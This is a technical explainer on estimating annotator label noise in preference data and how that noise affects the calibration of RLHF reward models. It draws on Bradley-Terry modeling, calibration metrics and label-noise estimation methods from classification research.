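# Estimating labeler noise to calibrate reward model confidence

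## How a reward model learns probabilities from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network trained to score responses, such as a chatbot's answers to questions, so that preferred responses get higher scores. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model learns from preference data. Each item contains a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or another AI model. Some labels are wrong, and researchers call these errors label noise or labeler noise. A reward model also gives a probability for every comparison, so wrong labels affect the meaning of that probability as well as the ranking of responses.

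Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A reward function fitted to their choices replaced the score that the game or simulator normally supplies. For language models, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples. They then sample pairs of answers from it, collect preferences and fit a reward model. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's answers, with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, where the reward model is still accurate.

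### The Bradley-Terry probability and its loss

A comparison contains no score, so training needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. Nearly all reward models use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(first response preferred) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Here Δ, the margin, is the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second, and σ is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 2.2 gives 0.90. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly gives the probability that one beats the other.

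The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged, so the zero level of the reward is arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Doubling every reward preserves every ranking but also doubles the differences, which raises a probability of 0.73 to 0.88. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair the same way and still differ widely in confidence.

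Training is logistic regression on reward differences. For each pair, the cross-entropy loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. The loss is 0.11 if the model assigned the preferred response a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it assigned 0.1.

This loss rewards honest probabilities, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that recorded labels favor the first response with probability q, and that the model's probability is s. The average loss is then

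−q log s − (1−q) log(1−s).

The slope of the expected loss with respect to s is (s−q) / (s(1−s)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the minimum is at s = q. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding result for the whole reward function. If annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry rule and every pair can appear in the data, the loss is lowest when the learned rewards match the annotators' own, up to an additive constant.

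The proof assumes that the loss reaches its minimum over the true distribution of pairs and labels, but real preference data are sparse. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that each response typically appears in only one comparison. N responses therefore give N/2 comparisons, while estimating a separate score for each response takes at least on the order of N log N. Nobody observes q for a given pair as a frequency, so the network has to infer it from other pairs with similar text. Sun and colleagues prove that this can work if the true reward varies smoothly enough with the network's numerical representation of the text.

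Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same likelihood but needs no separate reward model. It defines the reward of a response as a constant times the log-ratio of the response's probability under the language model being trained to its probability under the starting model. Minimizing the cross-entropy loss therefore trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

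### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In the standard illustration, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. For a reward model, the first response should win in about 80% of the pairs for which σ(Δ) = 0.8. "Win" can refer either to the recorded label or to the clean preference, meaning the judgment an annotator would have recorded without error. Published figures nearly always use the labels recorded in the dataset or benchmark.

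A reliability diagram shows how well a model is calibrated. It groups predictions into bins by stated probability and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between frequency and prediction across the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the data. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Log-loss is the cross-entropy loss computed on data that the model did not train on. Lower is better for all three scores.

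In an example with twenty pairs, a reward model gives the first response a probability of 0.9 in ten pairs and 0.6 in the other ten. The recorded labels favor the first response in seven pairs of the 0.9 group and six of the 0.6 group. The gaps between the predicted probabilities and the label frequencies are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10. The table also includes two other models on the same pairs and labels.

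| Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.719 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 |
| 0.65 for every pair | 0 | 0.228 | 0.647 |

The model that gives 0.65 to every pair has a perfect ECE because the first response won 13 times out of 20, but it doesn't distinguish between the two groups. The Brier score and log-loss penalize this failure. Both are proper scoring rules, which means predicting the true probability gives the best score on average.

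ECE and Brier score can also rank methods differently on real systems. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to state the probability that one response is better than another. The target was the share of a population that would prefer the first response, simulated by having an AI model answer under randomly drawn personas. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, a simple rescaling of the untrained model's raw scores gave a slightly lower ECE than reinforcement learning with a Brier-based reward (0.083 against 0.088), but a clearly worse Brier score (0.122 against 0.095).

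Preference datasets commonly store the preferred response first, so a simple count would show the first response winning every time. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, therefore enters each pair in both orders, with opposite labels. Its models, built on Qwen3 networks of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, had an ECE below 0.1 on the benchmark RewardBench, and the smaller ones were slightly overconfident whenever their predicted probabilities differed from 0.5. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examined reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four candidate responses. Better calibration tended to accompany higher accuracy, but the link was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact, checkable constraints.

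A reward model with low log-loss in training can still be poorly calibrated on new pairs. Guo and colleagues found that as training continued, an image classifier's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log-loss on test data got worse. Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident. This overconfidence arises even with perfect labels, so poor calibration alone is not evidence of label noise.

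### Three sources of disagreement

Annotators who see the same pair often record different labels. Some of that disagreement comes from close calls, which the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for. Sun and colleagues derive the model from one set of assumptions: each response has a fixed reward, each annotator adds a personal bias to each reward and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. If four annotators in ten choose the response with the lower reward, a reward margin of about 0.4 explains the split without any labeling mistakes. This kind of disagreement is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains no matter how well the reward is known.

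Annotators also make recording errors. They may misread a response, lose concentration or click the wrong button, even when one response is far better. At a margin of 5, the Bradley-Terry model gives the worse response only a 0.7% chance of being chosen. A few errors on such pairs therefore produce very large losses, which training reduces by shrinking the margins. To account for such errors, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people err at a constant rate however large the difference in reward.

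Annotators also disagree because their opinions differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Not counting ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The most common cause was length, with some people wanting a full answer and others a short one. Formatting, personal taste and ambiguous prompts also contributed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to such preferences rather than to annotator error. Their breakdown of causes is approximate, because they inferred it by reading a sample of the pairs and agreed only moderately with one another. They also found that standard reward models favored one response about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

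A Bradley-Terry model can represent a divided population up to a point. If 60% of people prefer the first response, σ(Δ) = 0.6 describes them correctly. But a single reward for each response cannot represent every pattern of opinion. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, and no assignment of rewards reproduces all three majorities. Dumoulin and colleagues warn more generally that a wrong model of annotators can produce a badly tuned language model, and that this is likely to happen with populations that have diverse viewpoints.

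Telling opinion from error usually takes repeated judgments of the same pair. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026), ten experts compared the same 200 pairs of diagrams of electron energies in crystals, and their choices sometimes departed from a numerical score. If two experts each departed from the score in 20% of cases, independently of one another, they would disagree in 32% of cases (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). For 44 of the 45 possible pairs of experts, the actual disagreement was lower than this kind of calculation predicts, because the experts tended to depart from the score on the same comparisons. Comparisons that are hard for everyone can produce a similar pattern, so Okabe and colleagues also accounted for difficulty before concluding that the experts shared a criterion that the score lacks. Treating every departure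 from the score as a mistake would have discarded that criterion.

### The flip equation

Here p is the probability that the clean preference favors the first response. It reflects close calls and differences of opinion, which would remain even if every annotator recorded their judgment correctly. Recording errors are a separate source of noise that p does not include. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates both by drawing clean labels from a Bradley-Terry model and then reversing some of them.

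Let ε be the flip rate, the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the clean preference. A recorded label can favor the first response in two ways. Either the clean preference favors it and the label survives, with probability (1−ε)p, or the clean preference favors the other response and the label flips, with probability ε(1−p). The sum is the flip equation, which Okabe and colleagues use in this form:

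q = ε + (1−2ε)p

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, q is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The equation moves every probability toward 0.5 and confines q to the range from ε to 1−ε, so with a flip rate of 0.2, even a unanimous preference appears in the data as an 80 to 20 split. The probabilities keep their order as long as ε is below 0.5, but at 0.5 the labels carry no information.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which is a special case of the equation with a flip rate of 0.05, because half of the random answers agree with the clean preference by chance. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they did not explain the choice of 10%, and fits the rate to data instead. The equation assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions and on every pair. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference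 Labels* (2026) allows different error rates in the two directions, with q = (1−ε₀)p + ε₁(1−p), where ε₀ applies when the clean preference favors the first response and ε₁ when it favors the second.

Ordinary training pushes the reward model toward q, which minimizes the cross-entropy loss. In the example, the margin settles near 1.05, less than half of the 2.20 that corresponds to p = 0.9. A model that reports 0.74 is calibrated to the labels in the dataset, so it will look better than one that reports 0.9 in any test that uses labels from the same annotators. But the reward is meant to reflect what people prefer, and the calibrated probability for that is 0.9. Reporting 0.9 requires knowing ε, which can't be determined from the recorded frequency alone, because 0.74 also results from p = 0.8 with a flip rate of 0.1 and from p = 0.74 with no errors.

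## How label noise is estimated in classification

The flip rate is hard to estimate because recorded labels mix errors with the preferences that developers want to learn. Researchers who train classifiers face the same problem. A classifier assigns an item, such as a photograph, to one of several classes, and it usually learns from a single recorded label per item. Several methods estimate the error rates from these labels without checking any of them, by relying on assumptions about the items, the errors or both.

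### The noise transition matrix

The noise transition matrix, T, has a row for each true class and a column for each recorded class. Each entry is the probability that an item of the row's class gets the column's label. With two classes it might look like this:

| | Recorded as class 1 | Recorded as class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True class 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| True class 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose an item belongs to class 1 with probability 0.8. Labelers mislabel class 1 items with probability ε₀ = 0.1 and items from the other class with probability ε₁ = 0.3. The item's recorded label is then class 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. This is the flip equation with a different error rate in each direction. A single flip rate ε corresponds to a symmetric matrix with 1−ε on the diagonal.

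Anyone who knows T can also recover the clean probabilities from the recorded ones. In the example, a clean probability p becomes a recorded probability of 0.3 + 0.6p, so a recorded 0.78 implies p = (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.8. With more classes, the equivalent step is to multiply the recorded probabilities by the inverse of T, as *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) sets out. For two classes, the inverse exists unless the rows of T are identical, in which case the recorded label carries no information about the true class. If the rows are nearly identical, dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the recorded probability.

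Most methods estimate one matrix for the whole dataset, which assumes that the error rate depends only on an item's true class. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, consider this reasonable for many datasets, since people are more likely to mistake a leopard for a jaguar than for a bathtub. But the assumption also implies that a blurred photograph of a leopard is no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one.

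### Anchor points

An anchor point is an item that belongs to one class with certainty. In the example, an anchor for class 1 gets the label "class 1" with probability 0.9 and "class 2" with probability 0.1. These two probabilities are the first row of T. One anchor per class is therefore enough to recover the whole matrix, if the probabilities of the recorded labels at those anchors are known.

Tongliang Liu and Dacheng Tao developed an early estimator of this kind, and Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2017) extended it to any number of classes in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. Their method trains a network on the recorded labels, including the wrong ones, so that the network's outputs estimate the probability of each recorded class. It then searches a large set of items for the one with the highest predicted probability of class 1, and uses the network's probabilities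 for that item as the first row of T. The rows for the other classes are filled in the same way. In a test on images of handwritten digits, they changed 70% of the labels for five of the digits, for example from two to seven. The method estimated the five error rates at between 65% and 75%.

Without anchors, single labels can leave T undetermined even when it is the same for every item. Suppose the clean probabilities range only from 0.1 to 0.9. The matrix above turns them into recorded probabilities between 0.36 and 0.84. A noisier matrix, with rows (0.84, 0.16) and (0.36, 0.64), produces the same recorded probabilities if the clean ones range from 0 to 1. The anchor method would choose the noisier matrix and overestimate the errors. *A Holistic View of Label Noise Transition Matrix in Deep Learning* (Lin, Pi and colleagues) describes estimators with and without anchors as versions of one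 procedure that finds the smallest matrix, by some measure of size, that can account for all the recorded probabilities. With two classes, this means finding the narrowest interval that contains them. *Beyond Images* (2022) notes that anchors can be scarce in practice, because few items belong to a class with certainty when the features, the measurements that describe each item, are of low quality.

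The method also depends heavily on the network's probability for a single item. Guo and colleagues showed that neural networks are often overconfident. If the network gives 0.97 at an anchor where the correct value is 0.90, the estimated error rate is 3% instead of 10%. Choosing the item with the highest predicted probability makes this worse, because it favors items whose estimates happen to be too high. Patrini and colleagues therefore used the item at the 97th percentile instead of the maximum in most experiments.

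Estimation error can fall slowly as data is added. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, point out that the best achievable error in estimating a probability at one point can shrink as slowly as n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of items, d is the number of features and α measures how smoothly the probability varies. With α = 1 and ten features, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much for a simple average.

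De Juan and colleagues replace the single anchor with a group of items. They split the data into two parts and use one to train a scoring function that separates items with the recorded label "class 1" from the rest. In the other part, they find the score threshold above which the share of "class 1" labels is highest, subject to a minimum group size. The proportion of each recorded label among the items above that threshold estimates the first row of T. The scores must rank items well but don't have to be accurate probabilities.

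They prove that the group method's error has two main parts. One is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. The other is a bias that grows with the share of items in the group that belong to another class, and it is larger when the classes have similar rows in T. These guarantees hold for finite datasets, whereas earlier proofs for some single-label estimators show only that the estimate becomes correct with unlimited data. In experiments on images of letters and digits, the anchor method's error stopped falling as the dataset grew, while the group method's error kept falling.

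### Confident learning

Northcutt and colleagues estimate T by counting the items for which a model confidently disagrees with the recorded label. Their algorithm, confident learning, has four steps:

1. Train a model on part of the data and predict class probabilities for the rest, rotating the parts until every item has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average predicted probability of that class among the items that carry its label.
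3. Assign each item to the class whose threshold its predicted probability reaches. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability, and if it reaches none, leave the item out.
4. Count the items for each combination of recorded and assigned class. Scale the counts up to the full number of items with each recorded label, then divide by the estimated total for each true class to obtain T.

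In the following example, 600 items have the recorded label "class 1" and 400 have "class 2". The model confidently assigns a class to 480 of the first group and 320 of the second.

| | Assigned to class 1 | Assigned to class 2 | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as class 1 | 360 | 120 | 450 and 150 |
| Recorded as class 2 | 40 | 280 | 50 and 350 |

The scaled counts imply 500 items in each true class. Of the 500 in class 1, 450 have the correct label and 50 do not, which gives the row (0.9, 0.1). The 500 in class 2 give the row (0.3, 0.7).

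The separate thresholds compensate for a model that is overconfident about one class, because overconfidence also raises that class's threshold. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the algorithm finds every label error and recovers T, up to rounding. The basic version of the proof assumes that every item has a definite true class, that correct labels are more common than any particular error, and that the predicted probabilities equal the entries of T. The thresholds in the example would then be 0.75 for class 1 and 0.625 for class 2. An item of class 1 has predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an item of class 2 has 0.3 and 0.7, so each reaches only the threshold for its own class. A more general version allows prediction errors that do not push an item across a threshold.

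Ambiguous items break these conditions. If an item belongs to class 1 with probability 0.8, its recorded label is "class 1" with probability 0.78, which is above the threshold of 0.75. The algorithm then treats any "class 2" label on such an item as an error. Out of 100 such items, 22 would be labeled "class 2", and 14 of those labels would be correct.

The algorithm also picks out individual labels that look wrong, so people can check or remove them. For instance, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles in the ImageNet photograph collection were labeled as the broader class "projectile". They released the method as the software package cleanlab.

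### Using several labels per item

Repeated labels make it possible to estimate T without anchors. Suppose all annotators have the same error rates and make errors independently given an item's true class. The table compares two explanations of their labels.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Items that belong to class 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Error rate on class 1 | 10% | 25% |
| Error rate on class 2 | 30% | 0% |
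| One label: "class 1" | 60% | 60% |
| Two labels: both "class 1" | 45% | 45% |
| Three labels: all "class 1" | 37.8% | 33.8% |

One or two labels per item can't distinguish these explanations, however many items there are. A third label does.

Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, prove that this holds generally. Three labels are necessary and sufficient to identify T and the clean class probabilities for an item whose true class is uncertain. The labels must come from the same matrix and be independent given the item and its true class. The rows of T must also be linearly independent, which for two classes means that they differ. Liu and colleagues prove sufficiency with Joseph Kruskal's 1970s theorem about recovering a hidden variable from several observations. They show that two labels are not enough by constructing different matrices that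 give the same joint probabilities. *InstanT* (2023) repeats the argument that, because both labels have the same distribution, the second adds only information about how often the two agree.

The theorem does not determine which class is which. With two equally common classes, an error rate of 80% produces the same pattern of labels as an error rate of 20% with the class names swapped, so researchers usually assume that fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The theorem also requires the exact probability of every combination of three labels, which would take unlimited data to obtain. In practice, a model has to estimate these probabilities from many similar items, because three labels on one photograph do not reveal its error rate.

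Independence is the most demanding condition. If the second annotator copies the first, three labels contain no more information than two. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves a related result for items with several tags, such as photographs that may show both a sea and a ship. Three noisy tags are not enough to identify the error rates of one tag if the other two are still correlated given that tag's true value.

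Many datasets contain only one label per item. In *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Song and Liu (2021) therefore also use the labels of similar items. They group each item with its two nearest neighbors, as measured by a neural network's numerical representation, and assume that all three belong to the same true class. They then count how often each pattern of one, two and three labels occurs and solve for the matrix that would produce those frequencies. This method uses far more of the data than methods that rely on a few anchors.

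The estimator requires neighboring items to have the same true class, and how often they do depends on the representation. Liu and colleagues report that in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, more than 99% of items met this condition when the representation came from a network trained on clean labels, but only around 80% did with weaker representations. Liu and colleagues also tested the estimator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after changing 30% of the labels. The average error in the entries of T was 0.145 with a representation learned from the noisy labels and 0.044 with one from SimCLR, a method that learns representations without labels.

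Two labels per item can suffice under stronger assumptions. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, assume that the annotators share a symmetric matrix, make independent errors, are right more than half the time on every class, and that the share of each class is known. In the simplest case, with two equally common classes, the flip rate follows from Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when annotators always agree:

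ε = ½(1 − √κ)

Two annotators who agree on 68% of items have a kappa of (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.36, which gives a flip rate of 0.2. When annotators have different error rates, the Dawid-Skene model (1979) estimates a separate confusion matrix for each one.

### Noise that varies with the item

If every item can have its own error rates, they cannot be determined from one label per item. Many combinations of clean probability and error rate produce the same recorded probability, as the flip equation showed for 0.74.

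If all items share one noise matrix, an anchor could help show which combination of clean probability and error rates is right for the other items. If the noise varies freely from item to item, an anchor reveals only its own error rate. Each new item then supplies one recorded probability but adds three unknowns (its clean probability and two error rates), so adding items never determines which combination is right.

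Estimators for instance-dependent noise have to restrict how the noise can vary between items. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists several approaches, such as assuming an upper limit on the error rate or treating an item's noise as a combination of the noise of its parts. Another approach assumes that items within a known group share a noise matrix. Liu and colleagues prove that informative features can then replace extra labels, if the features are independent of one another given the true class. With two classes, one label and two such features are enough to identify the matrix.

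A single matrix cannot be accurate for every group when the groups' error rates differ. If annotators flip 5% of labels on easy items and 35% on hard ones, an overall estimate of 20% is wrong by 15 percentage points for both. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found that a single matrix fails to capture the pattern of human errors, while de Juan and colleagues maintain that assuming a single matrix works well even where the noise may vary between items.

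### Forward and backward correction

Once T is known or estimated, developers can use it to correct the training loss in two ways. In both, the model's output represents the clean probability.

Forward correction passes the model's clean probabilities through T before comparing them with the recorded label. If p̂ᵢ is the model's probability for true class i, the cross-entropy loss for recorded class j becomes

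−log Σᵢ p̂ᵢTᵢⱼ.

With the example matrix and a predicted probability of 0.8 for class 1, the loss uses 0.78 if the recorded label is class 1 and 0.22 if it is class 2. The model no longer has to lower its clean probability to 0.78 to match the recorded labels.

Backward correction leaves the predictions alone and reweights the losses. If ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss for class i, the corrected loss for recorded class j is

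Σᵢ (T⁻¹)ⱼᵢ ℓᵢ.

In the example, the ordinary losses are 0.22 for class 1 and 1.61 for class 2, and the corrected losses are −0.01 and 2.30. An item of class 1 gets the correct label 90% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × 2.30, which equals the ordinary loss of 0.22 apart from rounding.

Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues proved in 2013 that backward correction gives the right loss on average for two classes. Patrini and colleagues extended the proof to any number of classes and showed that the result holds for every prediction the model could make. Their guarantee for forward correction is weaker because it covers only the minimum. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the same model minimizes both the corrected loss on noisy labels and the ordinary loss on clean labels.

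Forward correction nevertheless usually worked better in their experiments. They suggest that the inverse matrix makes training harder because its weights can differ greatly in size. With two classes and a flip rate of 0.45, for example, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5. Because some weights are negative, the corrected cross-entropy loss also has no lower limit, so a network can keep reducing it by becoming more certain of the recorded labels.

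### Results with artificial and human errors

The experiments by Patrini and colleagues became a standard reference for how much these methods can help and how hard it is to estimate T. On CIFAR-10, they changed 60% of the labels in five of the ten classes, for example by relabeling trucks as cars and swapping cats with dogs. Without correction, a 32-layer network reached 53.6% accuracy on clean test images. Forward correction raised this to 87.6% with the true matrix and to 77.6% with the matrix estimated from anchors. The same network reached 90.1% when trained without added noise.

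The estimate was much less useful on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with only 500 training images each. At the same noise level, accuracy was 17.1% without correction, 68.4% with the true matrix and 15.9% with the estimated one. These image results come from single training runs.

The gain was far smaller on Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, where forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. The gain may have been small because the errors vary from image to image. Patrini and colleagues calculated T by comparing noisy labels with curated ones for 50,000 images, so the weaknesses of the anchor method can't be the cause. Further training on the curated images raised accuracy to 80.4%, compared with 75.2% for a network trained on those images alone.

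*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied confident learning, which looks for label errors instead of correcting the loss, to three human-labeled preference datasets. The method flagged between 3.6% and 47.8% of the labels as suspected errors.

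## What carries over when the label is a comparison

A preference label can be treated as a two-class label, with the classes "first response preferred" and "second response preferred", so the algebra of the noise transition matrix carries over to comparisons. If the order of the responses is random, the matrix's two error rates reduce to a single flip rate. Estimating the matrix is harder, because the classification methods rely on items that belong to one class with certainty, or on several labels that share one true class, and preference data often contain neither. Pan and colleagues call such estimates brittle in reward modeling, where they consider it mathematically difficult to identify the matrix accurately.

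### Two definitions of the true label

A photograph of a leopard has the true label "leopard", whatever the labelers write, but the true label of a comparison can be defined in two ways. One is the better response, meaning the one with the higher reward. The other is the clean preference, which the Bradley-Terry model treats as a random draw that favors the first response with probability σ(Δ).

If the true label is the better response, an annotator who sincerely prefers the other response has mislabeled the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model this happens with probability σ(−|Δ|), where the margin |Δ| is the difference in reward between the two responses. The probability is 50% at a margin of 0, 27% at a margin of 1 and 2% at a margin of 4. The model's randomness is therefore a form of instance-dependent noise. Because the noise rate depends on the margin, estimating it means estimating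 the reward, so a separate noise estimator would add no information.

This kind of noise can be heavy even without recording errors. In a simulation with 300,000 comparisons, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew each label from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless versions. A margin of 0.68 on every pair would produce the same share.

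A single error rate for all pairs fits this definition badly, because it implies that annotators find the better response as reliably in a close call as in an easy one. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, tested a model of this form on fifteen datasets of wins and losses, from chess games to dominance contests among animals. They fitted it to 80% of the contests in each dataset and predicted the rest. On fourteen datasets, its probabilities were worse, usually much worse, than those of a model in which the stronger side's chances also rise with the gap in strength, although it often predicted the winner about as well. The exception was a group of hyenas whose contests were nearly all lopsided.

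If the true label is the clean preference, recording errors occur after the Bradley-Terry draw, as in the flip equation. A single flip rate is more plausible under this definition, since an annotator can click the wrong button on any pair. The definition also suits calibration better, because it keeps the close calls and differences of opinion that p is supposed to express.

The drawback is that single flips are hard to recognize. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that if a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed, even the best possible test for a flip, with the true reward known, has an error rate of 1 / (1 + e^|Δ|), where Δ is the reward margin between the two responses. At a margin of 1, that is 27%. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins on the order of log n, or about 11.5 for 100,000 pairs. At that margin, a clean preference goes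 against the better response about once in 100,000 draws.

Because flips are usually less common than intact labels, a label that contradicts the reward is weaker evidence of an error. Okabe and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a label is a flip. With a flip rate of 0.1, a label that favors the worse response is a flip with probability 0.86 at a margin of 4, but only 0.23 at a margin of 1. Most such labels on close pairs are therefore sincere, and a developer who deletes them removes minority opinions along with the mistakes.

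### Repeated labels and similar pairs

Three labels per photograph can identify the noise matrix because all three labelers are trying to report the same class. But annotators who compare two responses may each have their own clean preference. If these preferences are independent draws from σ(Δ), then any number of labels on one pair can determine only q, the frequency of the recorded labels, and not p and ε separately.

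The formula that converts Cohen's kappa into a flip rate counts sincere disagreement as error. Suppose every pair has a margin of 1 and nobody makes recording errors. Two annotators then agree on 61% of the pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.21 and a flip rate of 0.27. That flip rate is σ(−1), the rate at which sincere annotators prefer the worse response. The formula would work for questions with one correct answer that careful annotators would all give, such as which of two sums is right.

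The nearest-neighbor method, which replaces repeated labels with the labels of similar items, fails for a related reason. It works only if similar items share a true class, but the clean preferences for three pairs with a margin of 1 all agree only 41% of the time (0.731³ + 0.269³). That leaves how q changes with the margin as the basis for estimating noise.

### Large-margin pairs as anchors

As the margin grows, σ(Δ) approaches 1 and q approaches 1−ε. A pair with a very large margin therefore corresponds to an anchor point, and the share of labels that favor its worse response approaches the flip rate ε.

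No finite margin makes a perfect anchor. With a flip rate of 0.1, the share of contrary labels is 11.4% at a margin of 4 and 18% at a margin of 2.2. Averaging over a group of pairs, as de Juan and colleagues do with photographs, does not remove this excess over the flip rate, because the excess depends on the group's average of σ(−|Δ|). Adding data lowers that average only if the new pairs have larger margins.

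Large margins are likely to be scarce in preference data. Sun and colleagues note that both responses in a pair usually come from the same language model. Two such responses to the same prompt will often be similar in quality. If the margins were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, only about 13 pairs in 200,000 would have a margin beyond 4 in either direction. With a standard deviation of 2, about 9,100 would. For comparison, estimating a flip rate of 0.1 with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 labels on perfect anchors.

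The role of chance is hard to estimate without lopsided pairs, as the sports and animal data show. For each dataset, Jerdee and Newman estimated the typical margin and how often pure chance decides the winner, which is twice the flip rate. In the six sports and games, the typical margin was between 0.7 and 1.8, and the data were consistent with chance playing no role. In the human and animal hierarchies, the typical margin was between 3.5 and about 100, and the role of chance was much easier to determine. Jerdee and Newman attribute the difference to the even matches in sports, where small gaps in strength and a large role for chance fit the results equally well. They suspect that the matches are even partly because tournaments often admit only players of similar skill. Drawing both responses from one language model could also make pairs evenly matched, but the margins in actual preference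 data are needed to tell how evenly.

Developers could also create anchors, for example by pairing a good answer with a deliberately bad one. The error rate on these pairs measures carelessness on easy comparisons, and it applies to the rest of the dataset only if annotators are equally careless on hard ones.

### How the flip rate is confounded with the scale of the reward

Without large margins, a flip rate looks almost the same as a change in the scale of the reward. Let c be the scale, a number that multiplies the margin before the logistic function converts it into a probability. The flip equation becomes

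q = ε + (1−2ε) σ(cΔ).

For small x, σ(x) is approximately ½ + x/4. Substituting this gives

q ≈ ½ + (1−2ε) cΔ / 4.

For close pairs, the flip rate ε and the scale c appear only as the product (1−2ε)c, so labels on those pairs determine the product but not ε and c separately. A flip rate of 0.1 with a scale of 1 gives a product of 0.8, and so does a flip rate of 0 with a scale of 0.8. The table compares these two explanations. Its last column shows how many comparisons are needed at each margin for the gap between the two probabilities to equal one standard error of the observed frequency.

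| Margin Δ | q if ε = 0.1, c = 1 | q if ε = 0, c = 0.8 | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.598 | 0.599 | about 460,000 |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.690 | about 8,200 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 0.832 | about 210 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.961 | about 18 |

At a margin of 1, for example, the gap is 0.0051 and the standard error is √(0.216/n), so the gap equals one standard error at n ≈ 8,200 comparisons. The required number falls steeply as the margin grows because the first term that distinguishes the explanations is proportional to the cube of the margin. A gap of one standard error is weak evidence, and a gap of two takes four times as many comparisons.

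Even these numbers are optimistic, because they assume that the competing scale is exactly 0.8. If every pair had a margin of 1, an error-free model with a scale of 0.776 would give the same 0.685 as the model with flips, and no amount of data could separate the two. At a margin of 4, the fitted error-free scale would be 0.51. An unmodeled flip rate therefore shrinks the estimated scale by an amount that depends on the margins in the dataset.

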